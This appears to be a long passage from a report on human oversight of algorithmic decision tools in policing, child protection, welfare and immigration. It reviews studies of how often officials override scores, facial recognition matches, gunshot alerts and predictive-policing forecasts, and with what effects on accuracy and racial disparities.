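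The officers rarely find what the software missed, because the system deletes photographs it has not flagged. Most people who filter recommendations also rarely find what was missed. The PRECOBS operators made an unusual attempt to get round this limit by listing burglaries in the fringe.

Police may still act against a driver after rejecting a hit. One officer reviewed a flagged photograph of a driver holding up both middle fingers and saw no phone. He looked up the number plate anyway, found that the car had no insurance, and started a fine. The officer had the power to enforce insurance rules, but the designers had not meant MONOcam for this, and the driver came to his attention only because of a false hit. A record of the check would include the correct rejection but not what the police did next.

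### Deciding on a face match in the street

In live facial recognition, cameras film people in a public place, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, an officer receives an alert with both pictures and decides whether colleagues should stop the person. Police call this adjudication. The officer may have only seconds to decide before the person disappears into the crowd.

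Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, recorded the outcomes of 42 alerts at six deployments. Officers judged 16 alerts not credible and 26 good enough to act on. They lost four of the 26 people flagged in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Of those 22 matches, 14 were wrong and eight were right.

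The officers rejected a higher proportion of alerts than the PRECOBS operators did, yet nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were not the person on the watchlist. We can't tell how many of the 16 rejected alerts were correct, because nobody stopped those people. Fussey and Murray also observed a presumption in favour of intervening. This is understandable when an officer can check a match by asking someone for identification, but asking is already an exercise of police power over the person stopped.

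South Wales Police's system was even less reliable at first. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, it produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. Officers had to reject most alerts to be able to work at all. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), who drew on the London and South Wales trials, call the technology "assisted" rather than automated facial recognition. They argue that officers' discretion shapes what the technology does, and that it in turn shapes whom officers find suspicious.

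The software has since become far more accurate. The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition (2025) counted 2,077 alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, ten of them false. The force made 962 arrests after deployments. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference in error rates, but the imbalance is a reason to investigate whether there is one.

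Better software makes the human check harder to assess. In the 2018–19 trials, an officer who doubted an alert had a good chance of being right. At the 2025 rate, an officer who accepted every alert without looking would be wrong about once in 200 alerts, and would seem almost as reliable as a careful colleague. Officers may come to treat faces as the MONOcam officers treated number plates. A force could test for this by occasionally inserting a known false match and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

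### When a match becomes an identification

Many police forces also use facial recognition after a crime, to search a database for someone who resembles a person in a picture. Investigators have more time to check these matches than officers scanning a crowd, but serious mistakes still happen. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop (Kashmir Hill, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, 2020). A search using a poor image from the shop's security video had returned his driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed a line-up containing the photograph to a security contractor, who picked him out despite having seen only the video and not the theft itself.

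The contractor's identification did not independently confirm the computer match, because both relied on Williams's resemblance to the man in the video. A line-up of this kind is especially dangerous after a facial recognition search, since the software has picked the most similar face from a very large number of people. An independent check would have used evidence unrelated to his appearance, such as where he was at the time of the theft. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

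*Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), found 15 US police departments that had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". Facial recognition software ranks faces by similarity, so it will usually return a most similar face even if the offender isn't in the database. If an investigator writes "match" in a report and leaves out the other candidates and the image quality, the next reader will find it much harder to see that the result was only a lead.

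### Gunshot alerts reviewed by the vendor

The person who screens an alert does not always work for the police. ShotSpotter, a system sold by the US company SoundThinking, uses microphones across a city to detect and locate sounds that may be gunfire. Software first classifies the sound. A reviewer employed by the company then listens to the recording, looks at the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police. The company aims to complete the process within 60 seconds.

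There is a good case for speed, because someone may be wounded, and some sense in using central reviewers, who hear far more of these recordings than any police dispatcher would. But in that minute they can do little except judge the same sound that the software has just classified. They can't see the scene or ask a neighbour about fireworks. The police who receive the alert know even less about how doubtful it was, and they arrive expecting an armed person.

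In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from between January 2020 and May 2021 that ShotSpotter had confirmed as probable gunshots. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related offence for 4,556 of them, or about 9%. The other 91% were not necessarily false alarms, since people who fire a gun often leave before the police arrive, and officers may not find the cartridge cases in the dark.

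The uncertainty also makes it difficult for reviewers to improve, because a reviewer who mistakes a firework for a gunshot may never find out. A patrol that finds an empty street learns almost nothing about what made the noise. SoundThinking has advertised 97% accuracy, but that figure relies on police customers to report the company's errors, and officers who find nothing have little reason to report one. By contrast, a PRECOBS operator can check a week later whether there was another burglary, and an officer who stops someone after a face match usually finds out within minutes who the person is.

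## Overriding a score in child protection, welfare and immigration work

In casework, a score concerns a particular family or claimant, and its reader usually has a file to compare it with. Overriding the score is often a formal step that leaves a record, so overrides are easier to count here than in a police analyst's office. The agency determines how hard it is to override a score by choosing who sees it and when, who may depart from it, whether a supervisor must approve, and who must give reasons.

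Requiring officials to explain only their rejections can itself affect decisions. Suppose an official reviews 60 recommendations a day. Accepting one takes a minute, but rejecting one takes ten because the official has to write an explanation. Rejecting six adds almost an hour to the day, so an official who is unsure has an incentive to accept. The agency also doesn't learn why officials accepted a recommendation. It could ask for a reason in both cases, though busy officials might soon paste the same sentence into every file. It could also have officials record their own view before they see the score, which would show when the score changed their minds.

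### The hotline in Allegheny County

Researchers have studied overrides most closely in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls the county's child-protection hotline, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it, so staff decide only on the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. Since August 2016, they have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), to help them decide.

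For each child, the first version estimated the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The model used county records such as earlier reports, criminal history, mental-health services and public benefits, and turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20. Staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report, so one child could give the whole family a high score.

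In the process described in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a caseworker gathers information, assesses the danger to the children and recommends a decision before running the tool. The report and the tool's score then go to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. Only the caseworker therefore forms a view without the score.

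Very high and very low scores come with a default decision. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the rules in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, although the cut-offs have changed over time. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, staff see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is to investigate, and screening the family out requires a supervisor's explicit approval. If the score is below 11 and every child is 12 or older, a "Low Risk Protocol" notice recommends screening out, but staff can investigate without a supervisor's approval. The county has made it easier to add an investigation than to drop one. In the first version, the high-risk notice was a "mandatory screen-in" label, and supervisors who overrode it had to document their reasons.

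Investigators don't see the score, so it cannot directly influence what they conclude about a family. Before the county introduced the tool, screeners did not learn what happened to families after their decision. If that is still true, a screener could override scores for years without finding out which overrides were right. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that screeners also received little information about how the tool worked, and made a collaborative game of trying to learn more.

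### What staff did when the score was wrong

A computer fault let researchers see what staff did with wrong scores. In the tool's first year and a half, some database queries returned zero when a family did have a relevant history, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones and found that most were right or nearly right. The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, and staff had discretion over all of them.

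The tool changed which reports staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the county investigated as many as it had the resources for. But among families whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff still often overrode the label. They investigated 66% of the cases in which it appeared, and 57% of those in which it appeared by mistake, so they were more likely to override a false label than a correct one. We cannot tell how many of the investigations in falsely labelled cases the label caused, because staff might have investigated some of those families without it.

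They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those with a higher recalculated score for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators' decisions are a useful check on the recalculated score, which is only a prediction, because the investigators had visited the families and had not seen any score.

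If the label pushed the investigation rate up from 58% to 71%, staff should have investigated fewer of the high-risk families for whom it failed to appear. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the rate was about the same whatever score was on the screen, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This may be because the fault mostly hid the kind of history that stands out in a family's file, or because the tool's arrival made staff pay more attention to the records in general.

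De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped. Staff could look up the original records, which still contained the missing history, and they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The tool also gave a score without listing the facts behind it. A list might have exposed the fault, or staff might have relied on it instead of opening the records. The results may not hold for newer staff, who have learned the job with a score on the screen.

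The override rate depends on the counting method. By the figures above, staff screened out 34% of the cases with a mandatory label, but Cheng and colleagues put the share at 21%. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the label that staff saw. Cheng and colleagues counted individual children over a longer period and used recalculated scores, so their figure includes some children whose label never appeared on the screen. A county that published either number without this detail would tell the public little about how independent its supervisors were.

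### Racial disparities with and without the tool

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They reported that staff had cut the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with these data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the new figures, including those for two hypothetical rules, which are at the bottom.

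| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding holds even for a rule that investigates fewer children than staff did. The rule in the last row investigates only 26% of children, compared with about 47% for staff, and its gap is still larger than the staff's. This matters because the rule in the third row investigates 58%, which could widen the gap by itself. The gap under staff decisions was almost as small before the county had a tool, so these figures show that staff kept the tool from widening the gap, but not that staff and the tool together narrowed it much.

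At first the tool alone seemed more accurate than staff using it (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the new data staff were slightly more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle which is more accurate. An investigation affects whether a child enters foster care, so nobody knows what would have happened under the opposite decision. Staff also had a different aim from the tool, giving more weight to immediate danger than to what might happen over two years.

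To find out why staff departed from the score, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. One caseworker recommended investigating a family with a score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use by the mother with young children, untreated dental problems and a recent truancy case. The caseworker would have screened it out if it had included only one or two of these. In another case, the score was 20 because the family had a long history with public services, but the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families with a lot of official history too high and those with little too low. Black families in the county tend to have more such history, so correcting for it would also narrow the racial gap, which one supervisor described as an outcome rather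 than the intention.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers showed staff statistics on the racial gap before asking them how they made fair decisions, which may have influenced their answers. The interviews also took place three years after the period the statistics cover, and the county had changed the model by then.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, compared staff decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019 in which staff had a choice. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, although the overall effect weakened over time. Among the highest-risk reports it narrowed by 6.0 points, about two-thirds of the earlier gap for that group, and the reduction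 lasted. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about half, although that estimate is less certain.

The fall of 3.3 points is much larger than the change from 7.8 to 7.1 in the table. This may be partly because Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports instead of children and had several more years of data from before the tool. Cheng and colleagues credit staff with correcting the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk default with limiting human bias. Both could be right, because the first study compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, and the second compares them with staff working without it. But the two explanations suggest different rules for overrides. If the default narrowed the gap among high-risk reports, making overrides easier could widen it again.

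A tool may narrow a racial gap without setting a default decision. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection agency, Grimon and Mills randomized staff access to a risk score. Access reduced hospital stays for child injuries, as well as racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. The results suggested that the score freed staff to concentrate on other parts of the report. Only about 4% of the children in that agency's system were Black, so the result on disparities may not apply to Allegheny County, where about half of the reports involve a Black child.

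Allegheny County still uses the tool but replaced the first model in November 2018, dropping public benefits as a predictor and adding birth records. It introduced a third version in 2019, which Rittenhouse and colleagues describe as the latest. Most of the evidence on overrides therefore comes from a model that the county no longer runs. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey in which 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. Illinois and Los Angeles County had already shut down their programmes, and Oregon followed in 2022, although Los Angeles later began work on a new model with the designers of the AFST.

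### Rare overrides in Poland and unequal effort at the Home Office

In Allegheny County, supervisors overrode at least a fifth of the strongest recommendations, but clerks in Polish job centres rarely overrode theirs. From 2014, a computer program sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the program judged furthest from finding work, could get very little. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time for each person, some feared trouble with their superiors, and some believed the computer was more objective than they were.

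A rate that low suggests that the clerks' review was a formality, but it may understate how often they changed the result. Clerks put the questions to the person and entered the answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could in principle get one by recording an answer differently. The records would then show the clerk agreeing with a recommendation that the clerk had in effect chosen. Poland stopped using the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis.

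The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, to recommend which people its immigration enforcement staff should act on. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training manuals and other documents through freedom of information requests and described them in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2024). Officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that the case record is up to date, but they have to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject one. The Home Office says officials review every recommendation individually.

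Requiring reasons only from officials who reject a recommendation can be justified. Their reasons may reveal a fault in the tool, and having to write them discourages officials from letting off people they like. But in immigration enforcement, accepting a recommendation can lead to action against someone, and that person has at least as much interest in a reason as the Home Office. In Allegheny County, officials who want to leave a family alone also face the extra step, but the county can argue that overlooking a child in danger is the worse mistake. The Home Office would need a similar argument for its own rule. The manuals describe how much effort each choice requires, but not how that effort affects what officials decide.

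### Shared casework in Rotterdam

Many welfare decisions pass through several people, so it can be unclear who could have overridden what. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, studied how welfare work has changed in Rotterdam's department for work and income. Applicants used to start by talking to a member of staff. Now they fill in an online form, which a member of staff reads. Later contact is partly in person and partly through a screen, and much of it is spent gathering information, filling gaps and correcting mistakes in the city's records.

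Frontline staff thus do some screen-level work, and screen-level colleagues influence what happens when frontline staff meet a client. Kersing also examines how a data dashboard changed relations between the two groups. This division matters for overrides because each group may lack information the other has. Someone who works mainly with records can see that a client's details don't match but may never have met the client. A frontline colleague may know the reason, such as a recent separation, but not know that the mismatch has marked the client as a problem. Unless one contacts the other, neither has enough information to override the result with confidence.

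Correcting the data can also have the same effect as an override. If a caseworker fixes a wrong address and a warning disappears, the client benefits as if the caseworker had rejected the warning. Saxena and Guha, who studied a US child welfare agency for two years, call such efforts "repair work" and found that caseworkers had to fit it in despite limited time and resources. An agency that counts only formal overrides would miss these corrections and could conclude that its staff add little.

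Clients can supply corrections only if they know what the record contains. In December 2021, a benefit recipient whom Kersing calls Mrs. Ceylan asked a Rotterdam council committee to let citizens see all the data held on them, including files and notes. Kersing writes that benefit recipients are often unaware that municipalities collect and use their data, and seldom have the knowledge or resources to challenge a decision. A caseworker who relies on clients to spot errors may therefore never hear of them.

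### Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

Researchers can seldom vary the advice in a field study while keeping the case the same. They can in an experiment, so experiments are better for distinguishing automation bias from selective adherence, which some researchers call confirmation bias.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about employing schoolteachers, using a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority.

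The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants could also differ from the public for other reasons. In addition, the design would not detect automation bias in people who trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much.

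Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, surveyed 124 Dutch police officers online. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to go to cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system recommended one of the places, sometimes with a short explanation. Interviews with officers had established which choice would seem natural to them. For the cash machine robbery, it was a place near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars.

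Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, the average was 5.26 when the advice fitted their professional judgement and 4.73 when it did not. With an explanation, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Fit with their judgement had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explanations did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it.

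Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias. But the difference in trust was modest, and officers' average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even when the system contradicted them. The study also didn't define either location as correct, so it may have been sensible for officers to prefer the one that fit their years of experience. The article builds on a master's thesis, Selten (2021), *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, in which some officers chose without any recommendation. Including this group helps to show whether advice changes what people do, but the published article omits it and concentrates on trust. Selten also argues in the thesis that some confirmation bias is necessary, because officials who never weighed advice against their own beliefs could not catch a machine's mistakes.

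Explanations have also done little in other tests. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system among retired police officers and lay people. The combined explanations increased the officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions, and no type of explanation helped either group trust the system to an appropriate degree. Agencies that add explanations to the screen may therefore not get better overrides.

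*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger experiment on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The participants worked in human resources and banking, and public officials might act differently. But any overseer who sees one recommendation at a time, including one in a welfare office, may have no way to notice that a system treats two groups differently.

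### Why experiments and field studies may differ

Allegheny's screeners corrected many wrong scores while the Joint Research Centre's overseers missed the problem, and this may be partly because the screeners could look up more information. They had the caller's account and the county's records, and the fault affected individual families whose files contradicted the score. Someone in an online experiment has little beyond the short description on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues' result may therefore reflect access to independent information more than people's resistance to machines.

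Pressure at work can increase or reduce reliance on an algorithm. Earlier research links automation bias to complex tasks and lack of time, and Selten notes that a survey cannot reproduce the pressure on officers who have to cut off an escape route within minutes. The survey may therefore have underestimated automation bias. But people tend to rely less on a machine when they expect to answer for the outcome, and an experiment with invented cases removes that expectation. In a real agency, accountability can also increase reliance if managers question only those who override the algorithm, as some Polish clerks feared.

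Experience with a system may matter too. Officers in the survey encountered the mock AI system at most three times and never learned whether its advice was good. Staff who have used a reliable tool for years could come to check it less, as the MONOcam officers did with number plates. Taking part was also voluntary, and the final sample included only about 30% of the roughly 400 officers who received the survey.

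Field studies involve real people and real consequences, but they rarely allow a well-controlled comparison. The computer fault in Allegheny County did not occur at random, and nobody can observe what would have happened to a screened-out child if the case had been investigated. The experiments give better evidence that prior beliefs affect how people receive advice, while the Allegheny studies give better evidence of how often staff depart from it when they have a file, a supervisor and a default. Neither can predict the override rate in another agency, since rates ranged from less than 1% in Poland to about a third for Allegheny's mandatory label.

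## Turning a prediction into an instruction

Unlike a supervisor who overrides a risk score, an analyst who writes a weekly briefing can drop, reword or replace a forecast without leaving a record. The most detailed study of this work covers the Dutch police, where intelligence officers turned CAS forecasts into advice for the managers who schedule patrols.

Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, followed these officers at a station in a large Dutch city for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed their work for 565 hours and held 33 formal interviews, including some with the data scientists who built CAS and the managers who received the advice. She also did some of the work herself, and eventually taught new colleagues to use the system. With Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, she also published the study as the article *In the Land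 of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), a first account published after 23 months of the fieldwork, gives more detail on how police officers received the advice.

### How CAS marks a square on the map

The American program PredPol inspired CAS, which the police built themselves to avoid sharing sensitive data with a supplier. The data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and compiled a snapshot of each square for every two weeks of the previous three years. Each snapshot contained 47 predictors and recorded whether the crime in question happened there during a two-week period. Of the predictors, 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 described the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households.

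The forecasts came from logistic regression, a common statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. The method gives each predictor a weight, based on what happened in the past snapshots. To score a square, the program multiplies each predictor by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability, *p*:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

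p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x₁ to x₄₇ are the predictors for the square, b₁ to b₄₇ are their weights and b₀ is the constant. The program coloured a square only if its probability passed a threshold, and it produced new maps automatically every week.

The colours don't show which factors produced a square's probability. Suppose the constant is −5. In one square, past burglaries add 1.8 to the total and the population figures add 0.2. In another, these contributions are reversed. Both totals come to −3, a probability of just under 5%, so both squares get the same colour.

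Fred, one of the intelligence officers (all names are pseudonyms), said his advice depended on why CAS had marked a place. If many crimes had happened there, he could suggest that patrols drive around the area. If CAS had marked it because of demographic data, for instance because the residents had money, he thought the police should warn them to protect their homes. He couldn't tell from the map which to recommend.

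### What the intelligence officers had to add

In 2015, the police tested CAS for several months in five large cities. Evaluators from the police academy noticed that a group of back-office staff had become important in getting the forecasts to managers. Until then, these staff had mostly looked things up in police databases for colleagues. The job required no knowledge of technology or police work, and one of them described it as a shelter for officers with back problems or illnesses.

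The evaluators proposed that these staff, now called intelligence officers, update each forecast for local events, such as the arrest of a burglar. The officers would also add information, such as how burglars in the area usually got in, and explain why a crime was likely there.

Explaining was much harder than the other two tasks, because logistic regression picks up anything that helps to predict crime, whether or not it causes crime. Yet the data scientists thought the officers could do it without understanding the model. One said that the officers "just get the maps". Dennis, the lead developer, gave the example of an area with a drug problem, where the burglars might be addicts, who seldom prepare much, so perhaps the houses had poor locks. This guess is reasonable, but it would sound just as reasonable if the model had marked the square for some other reason.

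### Copying out every forecast

At first the officers were what Waardenburg calls messengers. CAS divided the week into 42 four-hour blocks and made forecasts for four types of crime, so an officer had to choose a block from a drop-down menu 168 times. Whenever a coloured square appeared, the officer typed the crime, time and neighbourhood into a Word document. One officer recalled that doing this well took a day or two.

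The officers listed every forecast because they were afraid of leaving out one that turned out to be right. They also assumed the managers would know what the forecasts were based on. But the managers knew even less about CAS than the officers did, and they found the lists too long. One of them, Rudy, said that managers were quick to ignore forecasts that were too broad. The data scientists weren't satisfied either and wanted the officers to "add color" to the predictions.

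### Choosing and explaining the forecasts

The officers then became interpreters and had to learn more about both the model and the managers. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why CAS had marked a square. One officer said that even knowing the three most important variables would help. The data scientists answered that the algorithm's results were not easy to explain, and sent a list of all the variables it used.

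So the officers looked for reasons in the police databases. They noticed, for example, that CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. When people come home from work to a broken window, the police report gives the whole time they were away, such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The officers concluded that CAS used only the start of that period, and suggested a different method. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting thefts from cars in an area closed to cars, Dennis answered that it was a parking area. Waardenburg does not establish which of them was right, but exchanges like these convinced the officers that the data scientists did not understand police work.

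The intelligence officers had much more success with the managers. They asked police officers for their views on printed forecasts and gave managers several versions of the advice to choose from. The managers wanted as little text as possible, with concrete details such as the names of possible suspects. The intelligence officers therefore cut the number of time slots from an average of 28 to five and the number of locations from an average of 56 to two. They annotated those that remained with possible causes, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners, and sometimes with people who had committed crimes in the area before.

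Only about one location in 28 now reached the managers, so the officers' reasons for choosing it mattered a great deal. One of their rules was to delete a burglary forecast if there had been no burglaries the week before, which removes the forecasts where the model might add most to what the police already know. Another reason had nothing to do with risk. Waardenburg and colleagues describe an officer, Louisa, who had to choose between two hotspots that came up regularly and two that never had before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places.

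Naming suspects is a more serious matter. The data scientists had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, although the model did use the distance to the nearest known burglar. When an intelligence officer added a name to a forecast, the advice was about a specific person whom the model had not identified. Reviewers who examined only the algorithm would not have found this.

### A 47% fall in burglaries

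During this period, burglaries at the station fell by 47% compared with the year before, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm in their internal communication. Waardenburg is more cautious, noting that criminals may have lost interest in burglary and moved to cybercrime.

The award is a reason for caution, because some station has the largest fall every year, and with 168 stations in the country the winner is likely to have had some luck. Waardenburg also doesn't compare the station with similar ones that used forecasts less. Even if better-placed patrols did prevent burglaries, the intelligence officers had already discarded most of the forecasts, so it's unclear from the fall whether the model or the officers were responsible.

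Because the managers believed in the forecasts and attributed success to CAS, they invited the intelligence officers to their regular meetings and gave them about 20 minutes at the start to present their advice. This increased the officers' influence, though they would soon stop using CAS.

### Replacing the forecasts

In the last stage, the officers became curators. Waardenburg takes the word from art museums, where curators first looked after collections and later decided what the public should see. The officers had raised their difficulties with Rick, the head of their department, who told them that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems" and encouraged them to use their own expertise.

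The officers asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool to store police reports, label them and look for patterns. The tool described past crimes and made no forecasts. To estimate when burglaries happened, it took a weighted average of the periods given in the reports, and the officers found the result easier to explain than the times CAS predicted.

For a while the officers still looked at CAS, but Wendy, another intelligence officer, said that they would already see the problem and then check whether CAS supported their judgement. This is a clear case of selective adherence, since a forecast that disagreed with them changed nothing. Later she said that they no longer referred to CAS at all, which means they had gone from editing the model's recommendations to replacing them entirely with their own judgement.

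The managers did not know this. Their slide now contained a short piece of advice without a source. One example was to test road users for alcohol and drugs at certain locations on weekend nights, because of incidents involving drunk or drugged people. Managers usually assigned staff as the officers suggested. The data scientists didn't know either, and believed the officers were making the predictions meaningful to the police.

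The officers' secrecy is only partly to blame for this. Rick told his department to keep the choice of tools away from the managers, saying they only needed a clear recommendation. The managers had asked for brevity, and some looked at their phones while officers explained their reasoning. Still, the managers could not reconsider the use of CAS if they didn't know that their advisers had dropped it. The data scientists also lost a source of criticism. The force's data professionals often judge models by user satisfaction, so they could even have taken the managers' contentment as evidence in favour of a model that no longer shaped the advice.

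Waardenburg followed one department closely, so the details may be specific to it. But she also attended regional and national meetings where intelligence officers from other stations came to agree that they needed to replace the predictions. This suggests the same thing was happening elsewhere, though it doesn't show how often.

### Why the officers gave up on the model

In Waardenburg's explanation, the officers could learn what managers wanted by talking to them, watching what they did with the advice and trying again, but could not find out why the model had marked a square, however long they searched. As they came to understand the managers better but not the model, their own analysis became easier to defend than the forecasts.

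This fits the sequence of events, but it leaves open how much of the obstacle was technical. Waardenburg says the amount of data and the number of predictions made CAS opaque in practice, even to the data scientists. Yet logistic regression is one of the easier methods to interpret. In the made-up example, anyone with the weights could see that past burglaries account for 1.8 points in one square and 0.2 in the other. CAS had 47 predictors instead of two, and many of them overlapped, so such a breakdown would not have revealed the causes of crime. But it could probably have shown whether a forecast came mainly from crime records or from population figures, which was Fred's question.

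That answer was harder to get because the data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year, and thought the police should develop such knowledge away from daily police work. A tool that listed the main predictors might have kept the officers interested in CAS for longer, or at least helped them reject it for better reasons.

Transparency might not have been enough to make the Dutch officers rely on the forecasts, however. Stuttgart's PRECOBS operators could see which criteria had set off an alert and still wrote most of the alerts themselves, which gained them more attention from patrols. The Dutch officers also gained status, moving from taking orders in a back office to being what Wendy described as a department with "a seat at the table". Opacity gave them a reason to distrust the forecasts, but their new standing may also have encouraged them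 to rely on their own judgement, and the study cannot separate these two influences.

### Advice that looked objective

One aim of CAS was to base police decisions on data rather than officers' gut feeling. Waardenburg and colleagues found that the officers who received the advice believed this had happened. One of them, Harry, said that a neighbourhood officer is "somehow subjective and has his own agenda", while the data might point to something completely different. Another had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that it "must really be a monster". Several assumed that they weren't clever enough to question it.

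They were in large part trusting the judgement of intelligence officers such as Louisa. In June 2018, CAS predicted a high level of nuisance, so she searched the police databases for a suspect who might be connected with it and added him to the briefing slide. Some officers at the briefing knew of him and objected that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance when he was a much tougher criminal. The commander ended the discussion by answering that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link".

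The officers at the briefing had local knowledge directly relevant to the choice of suspect, but the commander dismissed it in favour of a database search by a colleague, Louisa. The slide presented the name she chose in the same form as the nuisance CAS predicted, so her choice seemed as authoritative as the forecast. He might have been less ready to dismiss the officers' knowledge if the slide had made clear that the name came from Louisa and not from CAS.

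The same shift changed who set the priorities. Neighbourhood officers used to draw up the weekly list of tasks for patrols, but managers came to see these lists as messy and took over the job, relying mainly on the intelligence officers. One group's judgement had replaced another's, though many officers saw the change as a move from judgement to data. It may still have been an improvement, because the intelligence officers could see reports from the whole area and a neighbourhood officer might not.

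### Did the officers choose better places than the model?

The Dutch study doesn't settle this, because Waardenburg did not compare the forecasts and the officers' advice with the crimes that followed. The nearest evidence is in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which compared a model's predictions with those of crime analysts in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. The model and the analysts were each used to select the 150-by-150-metre boxes where crime was most likely. In most of the areas, each selected 20 boxes for every 12-hour shift.

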